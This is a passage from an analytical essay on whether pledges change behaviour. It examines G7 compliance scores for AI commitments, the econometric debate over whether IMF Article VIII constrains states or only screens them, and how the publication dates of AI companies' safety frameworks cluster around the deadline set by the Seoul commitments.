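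The group invites comments on its drafts and interim reports, and it may change a score after publication if new material emerges. It never attributes the comments, so readers can't tell whether a government persuaded the group to raise its score. The manual doesn't call for a second analyst to score each member independently, so there is no figure for how often analysts agree.

The group averages the members' scores and converts the result to a percentage:

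percentage = (average score + 1) / 2 × 100

If seven of the eight members comply fully and one complies partly, the average is 7/8 = 0.875, which converts to 94%. Partial compliance counts as half on the percentage scale, so a commitment scores 50% if every member only partly keeps it. Different records can produce the same score. For example, 88% could mean that six members complied fully and two partly, or that seven complied fully and one did not comply.

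### The scores from 2023 to 2026

None of the twenty commitments that the group scored for 2023 was specifically about AI. The closest was a promise to seek more trust across the "digital ecosystem" and counter authoritarian influence. For 2024, the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) includes one AI promise, about equal opportunities at work. The two AI promises for 2025 were to sustain investment in programs that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, and to adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains.

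| Member | Digital trust (2023) | AI and work (2024) | AI for smaller firms (2025) | AI in energy (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| France | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Germany | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Italy | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Japan | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| United States | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| European Union | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | 94% | 94% | 88% | 88% |

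Of the 24 scores on the three AI promises, 19 are full passes and five are partial. The averages are close to the group's overall results for 2024 (92%) and somewhat above those for 2025 (80%). Both 2025 promises had scored lower in the interim report, which covered actions only up to the end of December, with 75% for smaller firms and 81% for energy. Members may have done more in the spring. But if the scoring rule counts actions, as it did in 2024, some of the rise comes from counting them over a longer period.

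Final scores for the June 2026 summit in Evian are not due until shortly before the 2027 summit, and there may be little on AI to score. In *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance* (2026), the group's director, John Kirton, counted 172 commitments, but none on AI apart from ten about protecting minors online. However, in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026), his colleague Raphaël Bitter quotes agreed wording on common standards for assessing AI models and on sharing information about frontier models through a cyber expert group. Whether the group gives any AI score for 2026 may depend on how it classifies passages like these.

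### Canada's full marks for 2024

At Apulia, the G7 leaders promised to try to make sure AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". To score +1 on this promise, a member needed at least four "strong" actions. A member with one to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones, scored 0. Strong actions included retraining programs, research on how AI will change work, and projects with companies to create AI-based opportunities. Attending meetings, consulting labour organizations and expressing support counted as weak.

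Canada's entry has 27 dated items, from June 17, 2024 to March 7, 2025. About ten are meetings, speeches or joint statements, and one is an announcement that a minister would speak at a forum. Four describe the same program, the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, as different ministers opened or promoted it in different parts of the country.

Most of the large programs were not new. Rudolph and MacKellar note that Canada's AI safety institute was part of a CAD2.4 billion AI package in the 2024 budget. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that package in April 2024, two months before the summit, and it also funded three other programs in the entry.

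| Main actions in Canada's entry | Date | In the April 2024 package? |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership with the research institute Mila on cultural data | September 2024 | No |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, CAD200 million | October 2024 | Yes |
| AI Assist Program, for smaller firms | October 2024 | Yes |
| CAD79.1 million for an Ericsson telecommunications project | November 2024 | No |
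| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Yes |
| AI strategy for the federal public service | March 2025 | No |
| AI Compute Access Fund, up to CAD300 million | March 2025 | Yes |

Rudolph and MacKellar don't mark which of the 27 items they considered strong. In their conclusion, they name the compute fund, the regional initiative and the Mila partnership as examples. Without the four programs from the April package, it is debatable whether Canada took four strong actions. The Mila partnership is mainly about transparency and pay for people whose work AI developers use. Among the other items, the Ericsson project came with 190 new jobs and 1,200 student placements but was meant to improve 5G networks. Grants to companies around Ottawa went partly to drones that monitor avalanches. A generous analyst could still find four strong actions, but a strict one would give Canada a 0, which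 would lower the G7's average from 94% to 88%.

The score is nevertheless consistent with the group's rules. Actions from before a summit generally don't count, but there are exceptions. For example, multiyear funding that a government announced shortly before the summit counts if much of the money is likely to flow during the scoring period. And a member that has already completely fulfilled a promise gets full marks as long as it doesn't backtrack.

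These exceptions make sense for measuring compliance. A country that ratified a treaty last year has surely complied with a promise to ratify it. Leaving a policy in place is arguably also a decision, and a summit promise may stop a government from cutting a program. But crediting the promise would require some sign that the government had considered cutting the program. Canada was launching its programs under a new budget, so there is little reason to think they were at risk.

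Applying the same rule to Canada for the twelve months before the summit would be a simple check. I would be surprised if Canada scored less than +1, because the April package alone funded several programs of the kind that later counted.

### Which promises, and compared with whom

The three AI promises are a small and unusual sample. According to Scott (2026), in *G7 France*, a book published for the Evian summit, AI accounted for over 85% of 33 technology commitments in 2024 and just over 67% of 70 in 2025. The group therefore scored one of at least 28 AI commitments from 2024 and two of about 47 from 2025. All three are about spreading the use of AI or its benefits, and none is about testing or controlling dangerous models.

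The Global Governance Program replies that the selection, though not random, is systematic and meant to represent the summit as a whole. It also warns that the chosen commitments do not necessarily represent their own issue areas. The 94% is the score for one promise about work, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the G7's record on AI. The program also prefers promises that members can keep within a year and that leave public evidence, which probably raises the scores too.

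Some promises also require very little. In 2025 the members agreed to "sustain" investments in AI adoption, which a government with a suitable program could do by continuing it unchanged. ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a web page from Canada's industry department, lists what members are doing under the wider plan that leaders agreed that year. For one of the plan's four broad commitments, members shared "existing and planned" investments that align with it. The group that scores the promises counts a promise to continue a policy as a commitment because it limits a government's freedom to change course. Japan and the United States still got only partial marks for the promise to sustain investments.

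An older scheme from the same group would help separate such promises from more demanding ones. In *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, Juricevic (2000) rated the ambition of debt and trade promises partly by whether they maintained or changed the status quo, and counted phrases like "we will continue to" as maintaining it. Reporting AI scores separately for the two categories would show how much of the high average comes from promises to maintain the status quo.

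The missing comparison with non-members is harder to excuse. The manual has analysts compare scores across years, subjects and members, and with the G20 and BRICS. It also suggests comparing them with how well governments keep promises made at home. For example, Canadian governments elected between 2004 and 2011 had kept an average of 33% of their campaign pledges after one year, though they had about four years to keep them. None of these comparisons shows what a similar country did without making the G7 promise.

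Analysts could apply the 2024 rule to Australia, South Korea or Switzerland using the same kinds of public documents. If those countries also took four strong actions, the G7's 94% would look like normal behavior for rich countries during an AI boom. Future summits may leave fewer uncommitted countries for comparison, because guests now endorse some of the documents. South Korea, India, Brazil, Egypt and Kenya supported the Evian declaration on minors.

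The group does not claim that its scores prove causation. Its rules call for conscious new or altered effort, but a government that fulfils a promise by chance can still get credit. According to the manual, only detailed process tracing could show that a summit promise caused an action. The Global Governance Program is less careful when it proposes multiplying each member's compliance by the size of its economy to indicate a summit's potential impact. This would credit the summit with whatever large economies were going to do anyway.

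The scoring might itself affect behavior. In 2015 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, cited the group's figures of about 80% for the G7 and 87% for Germany, in remarks that Rudolph and MacKellar reprint. She added that the members would check their progress again the following year. If ministers keep their promises because they expect to be graded, a study of the promises alone would miss the effect of the grading.

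### Attempts to explain the differences

Researchers in the group have looked for features of a promise that go with higher scores. They code more than twenty "compliance catalysts", such as a deadline, a numerical target or a named agency. In energy, *G7 France* (Kokotsis 2026) reports 86% compliance with ambitious, strongly worded promises and 81% with weakly worded ones. High scores could still come from easy promises, because the manual's simple measure of ambition is whether a promise names an action, a goal or both, and a promise can name both while asking for nothing new. Leaders may also choose strong verbs for things they already intend to do, in which case the wording does not cause the compliance.

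Evidence from development policy fits the suspicion better. Dobson (2026), in *G7 France*, finds that high compliance there consistently came from low-cost actions directly within leaders' control. The G7 Research Group has also used a machine-learning tool, developed by Jessica Rapson, to predict compliance with one summit's promises, and it predicted 86% compliance for those on digital matters. Such a tool could predict scores well without showing whether the promises mattered. The AI scores in particular have almost no variation to explain, with 19 full passes, five partial passes and no failures.

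### Companies describing their own practice

The G7 has also asked AI developers to make commitments. In October 2023 its leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for organizations developing advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The following year they asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor the code's use. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes the task as monitoring use by organizations "choosing to implement it". After a pilot, the G7's digital working group finalized the reporting framework, as the Italian government's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* records.

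The OECD opened the framework in February 2025 and published the first reports that spring. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the participants. Participants answered questions about how they currently identify and manage risks, secure their systems, report on their models, handle incidents, label AI-generated content and invest in safety research. In that first version, the OECD did not ask what companies had changed because of the code.

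Self-reports can contain information that outsiders cannot otherwise get, such as who inside a company can delay a release. They also help hold a company to its word later, because a false statement is easier to challenge than silence. But they are weak evidence of the code's effect. Companies decide whether to report, so careful companies may be overrepresented, and a company that wants to look responsible will choose examples that support that image. The first reports also came more than a year after the code, too late to serve as a baseline.

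Repeating the questions every year would at least show whether the answers change, though a company might only have learned to write better ones. Asking companies directly what they changed because of the code might not settle much, because their answers could be biased in either direction. Some would credit the code to please the G7, and others would rather say that they had been doing it all along. As with the White House commitments, a dated internal document would be better evidence than either answer.

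## The IMF dispute over whether treaties constrain states or only attract the willing

Treaty scholars were familiar with high compliance scores like the G7's long before anyone scored AI commitments. By the early 1990s, a group of political scientists and lawyers had found that states generally keep their treaties, with little threat of punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that finding but not the lesson others drew from it. They argued that most treaties require little change, as the whaling quotas illustrate, so states have little to gain by cheating and there is little need for enforcement.

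### Depth of cooperation

The managerial school, as its critics called it, had a good case. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and others argued that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. They fall short because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money or staff to carry it out, or because the economy changes in ways they can't control. If they are right, a promise doesn't need penalties to work, and punishment is a poor remedy. Retaliation often does more harm than the violation did, it can hurt states that have complied, and it may alienate a government whose support the others will need later. It makes more sense to settle disputes about meaning, offer technical and financial help, and make everyone's conduct visible. Visibility can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a state that expects to be discovered expects to gain less from cheating.

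Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to join, so one can learn little from a low rate of violations without knowing how hard the treaty was to keep. They compared this to a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

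Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country's tariffs would have been 40% without a treaty and the treaty caps them at 30%, the treaty's depth is 10 percentage points. If they would have fallen to 30% anyway, its depth is zero. Depth measures what the treaty requires, so a deep treaty can still fail if states ignore it. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what states would have done otherwise from their conduct at the time of signing or from the trend before it.

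A simple model of two countries with 100% tariffs shows why deeper agreements need harsher punishments. Both countries gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. With the assumed payoffs, the threat of suspending the treaty for two periods is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of abandoning it forever supports a cut of only about 37%.

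The historical record gives this some support. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, and when trade rules became stricter, governments also made retaliation against violators more automatic. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they required large cuts without much enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing, so the old trend was no longer a good guide to what would have happened without the treaties. That is reasonable, but it shows how much a judgment of a treaty's depth depends on a counterfactual that scholars can dispute. Downs and colleagues also concede that their argument fails if states are rarely tempted to cheat.

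### Article VIII and the first estimate

Political scientists then spent years studying one promise for which good data existed. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, a state promises not to restrict current payments. If a resident owes money abroad for imports or interest, the authorities must make foreign currency available to pay it. A government running short of foreign currency has an obvious reason to break this promise.

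IMF members can put off accepting Article VIII. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) estimated that a country had only a 50% chance of accepting it within 31 years of joining. Acceptance is legally binding and permanent, but the IMF offers no direct reward for it and very rarely uses its formal powers against violators. In practice, then, the promise is more like a voluntary pledge than its legal status suggests.

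Simmons argued that markets enforce the commitment. By signing, a government stakes its reputation with investors and traders on a clear written standard, which the IMF's board interprets. Regular consultations with IMF staff make its conduct visible, and outsiders can put pressure on it if it backslides. By 1997, 38 signatories had perfect compliance records, but the Dominican Republic had restricted payments in all 31 years Simmons studied.

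Across 3,100 yearly observations of up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signers restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations (26%) and non-signers in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%), a raw gap of 50 percentage points. After controlling for economic conditions such as growth, reserves and the balance of payments, Simmons estimated that signing made a country up to 27 points less likely to restrict payments. The effect was strongest for countries that had recently lifted restrictions, which fits the idea that they were trying to rebuild their reputations.

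### Modeling the decision to sign

Von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that these controls leave out anything nobody measured. A government that comes to favor liberal economics may, for that reason, both sign Article VIII and stop restricting payments, but no dataset records its change of view. The IMF made this problem worse because its staff first urged members to remove their restrictions and usually recommended signing only after members had made progress.

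The timing fits this account. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing. After controlling for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish countries in those four years from countries that had already signed. Even long before they signed, future signers restricted less than countries that never did.

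To separate the treaty's effect from these differences, she used a selection model, which estimates the decision to sign together with the behavior that follows. Leaving out constants, it has three parts:

- a state signs if wγ + μ > 0
- a signer restricts payments if xβₛ + εₛ > 0
- a non-signer restricts payments if xβₙ + εₙ > 0

Here w and x are measured conditions, γ and the βs are their weights, and μ and the εs stand for everything unmeasured. The key quantity is the correlation between μ and ε. If a country signs even though its measured conditions made signing unlikely, unmeasured factors probably led it to sign, so its μ is high. If such countries also restrict less than their measured conditions predict, the same factors are probably affecting both decisions, and that difference in restrictions should not be attributed to the treaty.

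Von Stein found a correlation of −0.53 for signers, consistent with the pattern just described. For non-signers it was −0.34, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. She then predicted how a country with the average non-signer's characteristics would behave with and without signing. In the first year after a country had lifted restrictions, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points. From the second year on, it made almost no difference, whereas a standard model estimated a reduction of 23 points. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the standard estimate to selection.

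She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Preparing to sign takes enough effort that governments with no intention of complying stay out, so markets can learn something true about a government from its signature, even though signing does little to make it comply.

### Simmons and Hopkins reply

In the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. Governments that sign mostly intend to comply, but they later meet conditions they did not foresee, and those that have staked their reputation should then try harder than others to avoid imposing restrictions. Evidence that willing governments are more likely to sign therefore does not rule out an effect of signing.

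They also disagreed about how to interpret changes governments made before signing. If a government lifts restrictions because it plans to sign, the treaty deserves some of the credit, and the usual estimates of its effect are too low. Von Stein considered this unlikely, partly because restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing. That doesn't fit well with the idea that governments were carefully building a reputation, though some may have reimposed restrictions because of a crisis. As with the Frontier Model Forum, the dates alone aren't enough to resolve this.

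Their statistical objections were more damaging. A selection model needs at least one variable that affects signing but has no other connection to restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins noted that von Stein gave no theoretical reason why any of her variables met this condition. Without such a variable, the model can separate selection from the treaty's effect only by relying on an assumption about how the hidden factors are distributed, and von Stein assumed a two-dimensional bell curve. She had also included a marker for the years after a country signed. Only signers can have such years, so the marker predicts signing perfectly, and the standard method then has no valid solution. Simmons and Hopkins found that her model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999.

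They then changed her modeling choices one at a time. For a country one year past its last restriction, the results were:

| Model | Reduction in chance of restricting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons's original (logit) model, rerun | 26 points | 20 to 32 |
| The same with a probit curve | 22 points | 17 to 27 |
| Simmons's model with von Stein's controls for time | 12 points | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's model, assuming no hidden selection | 16 points | 3 to 31 |
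| Von Stein's full model | 13 points | −4 to 29 |

Logit and probit are two standard curves for turning a country's characteristics into a probability. The controls for time account for the likelihood that a country which restricted payments last year will do so again. Simmons used smooth curves for this, while von Stein mainly used separate markers for the first years after a restriction. Both are defensible, but changing from one to the other cuts the estimate by more than half. Allowing for hidden selection within von Stein's own model lowers it by only 3.5 points.

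Much of the apparent disagreement about selection was therefore about how to handle time. Von Stein's full model is also too imprecise to settle the question, as its interval includes both zero and Simmons's original estimate. These results undermine the claim that selection explains most of the effect, but they don't show that hidden selection was small, because they rely on the same estimator that Simmons and Hopkins had just rejected.

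### Matching signers with similar non-signers

For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which compares each signer with a non-signer that looked almost the same beforehand. They divided the data into six-year windows. In 66 of these, a country signed in the fifth year, so the window covered its conduct for four years before signing and one year after. They could compare these with 1,634 windows that had no signing.

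Simmons and Hopkins next estimated a propensity score for each window, which is the probability that a country would sign given its measured characteristics. The score averaged 0.43 for signers and 0.02 for the rest, so most non-signers were useless as comparisons. They then paired each signer with a non-signer that had a similar score and had restricted payments equally often in the first four years. To capture political will, which von Stein had treated as hidden, they included signs of it in other policies, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They found acceptable partners for 42 to 47 of the 66 signers, depending on how they filled in missing data, and checked that the two groups were alike on dozens of measures.

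Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by an estimated 17.7 percentage points that year (95% interval −0.7 to 35.6) and 24.2 points the following year (3.9 to 43.1). These estimates are close to Simmons's first one, and matching made them less dependent on choices like those in the table.

Matching makes a strong assumption too, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. It assumes that once two countries match on everything measured, no hidden factor makes one of them more likely both to sign and to comply. One of their matched datasets gives a reason to doubt this. In it, 66% of the signers were still restricting payments in the year before they signed, a far higher share than among signers generally. The IMF seldom let a country sign while it had restrictions, so many of these governments must have lifted them at about the time they signed. They may have lifted them in order to sign, which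 would be an effect of the treaty. But a new finance minister could also have decided on both steps that year, and matching countries on their earlier records can't account for a decision made later.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Von Stein estimated what signing would do for a typical non-signer, depending on how many years had passed since its last restriction. Simmons and Hopkins estimated the effect around the date of signing, and only for countries that had a close match. These two effects could differ even if both methods worked perfectly.

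### Later tests

If a treaty only attracts the willing, it should stop mattering once a less willing government takes over. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, tested this with changes of government from right to left. Using an automated search for the best-matched countries, they found that such changes weakened the effect of Article VIII but did not remove it. This is some of the better evidence for constraint, because the new government faced the obligation without sharing its predecessor's preferences. It still relies on matching to deal with hidden differences between the countries.

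Researchers can also try to measure preferences directly. Political scientists use spatial models to infer the positions of legislators or states from their past choices, which for states are often votes in the United Nations. In 2013 Yonatan Lupu applied a spatial model to the selection problem in treaty research. Researchers can use a state's estimated position to help match it with others that were about as willing to join. This lets them measure some differences they previously couldn't observe, though a state's general leaning may reveal little about its government's plans for a particular policy.

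Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, modeled both decisions together, as von Stein had, but without assuming that the hidden factors follow a bell curve. Instead, they tried many shapes and kept the one that fitted best. Using 2,288 observations, they estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by an average of 5.9 percentage points for signers, and would have reduced it by 10.5 points for non-signers. For signers, the effect stayed between 5 and 10 points for about a decade. They concluded that the treaty both constrains states, as Simmons argued, and screens them, as von Stein argued.

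Two findings complicate that verdict. Among signers, Braumoeller and colleagues found that the hidden factors favoring signature were associated with more restrictions, the opposite of what von Stein had found. Their estimate for signers also changed only from 5.9 to 5.7 points when they assumed no hidden selection, so something else must explain why it is so much lower than Simmons's.

Braumoeller and colleagues' simulations are more convincing about the danger of matching. They generated data with a known effect and a hidden cause of both signing and behavior. Matching missed the true effect by between 41% and 145% on average, while the flexible model missed by 7% at most. However, they had built in a variable that influenced only signing. For the IMF, the variables they used for this purpose were the shares of countries worldwide and in the same region that had already signed. Simmons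 had found that a signer was much more likely to restrict payments if its neighbors did, since investors compare them. A region full of signers probably has fewer restrictions, so the regional share may well affect a country's behavior directly.

### How strong hidden selection would have to be

Signers restricted payments in 26% of observations. Without any assumptions, the share had they not signed could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the effect of signing could be anything from a 26-point increase in restrictions to a 74-point reduction. The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind in 1990. They are usually too wide to be of much use, and narrowing them requires an assumption.

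Sensitivity analysis makes the assumption explicit by asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. In the simplest version, the hidden factor is either present or absent and works the same way in both groups. Then:

bias = (effect of the factor on behavior) × (difference in how common it is among signers and non-signers)

A hidden factor, such as having a minister determined to liberalize, might explain some or all of the matching estimate of 24.2 points. If such a minister lowers the chance of restrictions by 40 points, these ministers would have to be about 60 points more common among signers than among their matched partners, for example 80% against 20%, to explain the whole estimate. That is a large difference between countries that otherwise look alike. But a difference of only 10 points, such as 55% against 45%, would lower the bottom of the interval to zero.

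A gap of 10 points is plausible, given how the IMF decided whom to encourage. It would take a fair amount of hidden selection to explain away the best estimate, but very little to undermine the evidence that the effect is not zero. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a version of this sensitivity analysis for matched pairs, which calculates how much two apparently identical countries' odds of signing could differ before the result might be due to chance.

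Taken together, these studies make a modest constraining effect more likely than none, especially in the first years. They don't support a precise figure.

### What carries over to AI pledges

AI pledges offer much less data. The IMF data include 100 signings over three decades and measure the same yes-or-no outcome every year. Company AI pledges have at most about twenty signers and a few years of history, and what counts as a good safety test changes with each generation of models. Even with more than 40 matched pairs, the interval around the IMF estimate of 24.2 points was 39 points wide. Intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the sample, so twenty pairs of similar data would give an interval about 58 points wide, too wide to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. Finding twenty good matches would also be hard, because few companies that could build frontier models have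 stayed out of every pledge. A selection model would do no better, because it has more to estimate.

The size of the IMF effect doesn't apply to AI commitments. Simmons's explanation depends on a precise standard, regular reviews and an audience that can punish a government by moving its money. AI companies have investors and customers who might object to a broken promise, but their commitments are vaguer and no official body examines each signer every year. Companies can also withdraw from their pledges, while Article VIII is permanent.

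AI pledges may also screen signatories less strictly than the IMF did. IMF members usually had to remove restrictions before the staff encouraged them to sign, whereas AI companies have signed without anyone first checking their practices. A signature on an AI pledge is therefore weaker evidence of a company's intentions. Selection can still be strong, because the leading developers the White House approached first had more staff and money for safety work than most of their rivals.

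Some of these methods are still useful with only a handful of companies. Researchers can set the baseline well before signing, because comparing only the year before with the year after would have missed most of the change among IMF members. They should measure the trend as well as the level. If companies have been doubling their safety tests every year, a pledge to double them again requires nothing beyond the existing trend. Researchers should also say in advance whose behavior they want to explain, and publish the results of every reasonable model.

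Sensitivity analysis does not need a large sample. Suppose that signers are 60 points more likely than non-signers to publish a safety framework. If having a safety team raises the chance of publishing by 70 points regardless of signing, and such teams are 80 points more common among signers, the difference in safety teams accounts for 56 of the 60 points. A critic who thinks those numbers are too high can propose others, and researchers could then check them.

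The test based on changes of government can also be applied to companies that change their leadership or owners. If a new chief executive cared less about safety but kept running the promised safety tests, that would be better evidence of constraint than the same behavior from the executive who chose to sign. Such changes are too few to average over, so researchers would have to study each one closely, looking for records of whether anyone proposed dropping the safety tests and whether the pledge came up in the decision to keep them.

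## The Seoul commitments and what publication dates can show

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easier to check than most AI pledges because they set a deadline for a public document. The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 had until the Paris summit, which opened on February 10, 2025, to publish a safety framework. Four more companies joined three days before the summit opened. If the pledge influenced these companies, it should have affected when they published.

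### Twenty signatories and their dates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023 and has tracked them since. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve signatories with a published framework and six without one. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

| Signatory | Joined | First published a framework |
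|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 21, 2024 | September 19, 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 21, 2024 | December 18, 2023 |
| Google | May 21, 2024 | May 17, 2024 |
| Magic | February 7, 2025 | 2024 |
| Naver | May 21, 2024 | 2024 |
| Meta | May 21, 2024 | February 3, 2025 |
| G42 | May 21, 2024 | February 6, 2025 |
| Amazon | May 21, 2024 | About February 10, 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 21, 2024 | About February 10, 2025 |
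| xAI | May 21, 2024 | February 2025 (draft) |
| Cohere | May 21, 2024 | February 2025 |
| Nvidia | February 7, 2025 | By March 2025 |
| IBM | May 21, 2024 | Summary of existing practices only |
| Samsung | May 21, 2024 | Framework for on-device AI only |
| Inflection AI | May 21, 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | May 21, 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 21, 2024 | None by December 2025 |
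| Zhipu AI | May 21, 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| 01.AI | February 7, 2025 | None by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | February 7, 2025 | None by December 2025 |

MLex (2025) reported the four late signatures on the day the UK government added them to its list. Meta (2025) and G42 (2025) released their frameworks on known days, but some of the other publication dates are less certain. The file name of Amazon's framework contains both "2-7" and "2-9", so the company was apparently still editing it the day before the summit. Microsoft later wrote that it had announced its framework during the summit. xAI's draft has February 20 in its file name, but Çelebi (2025) reports in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company released a draft at the February summit, which the article mistakenly places in Seoul. The file name of Cohere's framework includes only the month. For Naver,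 the year comes from the bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

METR's count is the latest full one. Several companies revised their frameworks in 2026. METR has recorded five new versions of Anthropic's since February, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five companies were already among the twelve METR counted, so these revisions don't add to the total. Some of the other eight signatories may have published since December 2025, but for reasons explained below, publications that late would be little evidence of the Seoul commitments' effect.

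Twelve of twenty is 60%, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight companies as having failed to honor their commitment. Adding IBM and Samsung to the twelve would raise the rate to 70%, while requiring more than a document would lower it. Nine days after the summit opened, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) concluded that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment.

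### What the dates rule out

Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks months before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't have caused them. Instead, the pledge drew on their frameworks and Google DeepMind's, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Google DeepMind's case is slightly less clear, because it published four days before the signing and probably knew what was coming. But as with the Frontier Model Forum, the work must have begun before the signing, and two competitors already had frameworks.

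*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) states that twelve companies published frameworks "following the AI Seoul Summit", but only nine of them did. One of the nine, the California start-up Magic, published in 2024 and signed the pledge the following February, probably because it already had what the pledge required. Nvidia may have signed for the same reason, since its framework came out within weeks of its signature.

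Publication dates limit how large an effect the Seoul commitments can have had. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework by December 2025, a compliance rate of 62.5%. Three of the ten published before signing, so the commitments can have led at most seven companies, or 44% of the signatories, to publish. They may have had no effect, because all seven might have published anyway.

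Which document counts as a company's first framework is also debatable. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the UK government asked leading developers for their safety policies in nine areas, and MLex reports that seven companies shared theirs. One of its questions was how a company decides whether to develop and deploy increasingly capable models, and under what conditions it would consider deployment unsafe. Safety frameworks are meant to answer much the same question. Amazon said in its *AI Safety Summit* response that it used "risk-based approaches" to evaluate its Titan models, and Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) linked many of its answers to the White House commitments. If such answers counted as frameworks, Amazon and Microsoft would also have published before Seoul, and the largest possible effect would fall from seven companies to five.

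METR's narrower definition seems better. In its 2025 framework, Amazon specified capabilities, such as guiding a non-expert through building a biological weapon, that would stop a model's release until safeguards were in place. A general description of risk-based evaluation doesn't commit a company to anything that specific. But researchers should choose the definition before they look at the dates, because the choice changes the answer.

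### The two weeks before the deadline

Of the seven original signatories that published after signing, only Naver did so in 2024. The other six published in February 2025, most or all within about nine days.

A simple calculation shows how unusual this would be if the deadline had no influence. There were 266 days from the day after the Seoul signing to the end of the Paris summit on February 11, 2025. Suppose each of the seven companies was equally likely to publish on any of those days, regardless of what the others did. The chance that a given company would publish in the last fourteen days is p = 14/266 = 1/19. The chance that at least k of the seven would do so is then:

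P = Σ C(7, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 7

C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j companies out of seven. Because some of the dates are uncertain, it is worth doing the calculation in more than one way:

| Companies assumed to have published in the last two weeks | Number | Chance under an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, xAI | 6 of 7 | 1 in 7 million |
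| The same without Cohere and xAI | 4 of 7 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Only Meta, G42 and Microsoft | 3 of 7 | 1 in 230 |

Even the most cautious version of the calculation makes an even spread of publication dates hard to believe. The signatories fixed the deadline nine months in advance, which weakens the usual objection that researchers can find a cluster in almost any data if they choose the window afterwards. The window's two-week width is still arbitrary.

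The figure of 1 in 7 million is the chance of this cluster if companies chose their dates at random and independently, not the chance that Seoul had no effect. But companies watch their rivals, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also belong to the Frontier Model Forum and might have coordinated. In the extreme case, where one company picked a date and the other five followed, only one date would be left to chance, and the probability of the cluster would be about 1 in 19.

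The OECD also launched its reporting tool for the G7 code that week, on February 7, so staff at several signatories may have been preparing safety documents for it. Drafts of the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for similar frameworks, had been public since November 2024.

The most serious rival explanation is that companies timed their publications to the summit itself. Summits attract journalists and ministers, so a company with a safety document has a reason to release it then, whether or not it has promised to. Google DeepMind published just before Seoul without having made such a pledge, and seven companies shared policies before Bletchley because the host government asked them to. But no earlier month came close to the six new frameworks published in one month around the Paris summit.

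Zach Stein-Perlman, an outside observer, also predicted the cluster. When Meta published its framework on February 3, he wrote in a forum post, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, that several more would appear within a week, as companies tried "to look like they're meeting the Seoul summit commitments". At least three did. A correct prediction is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, which is easy to invent. But someone who thought that companies just wanted publicity at the summit could have made the same prediction.

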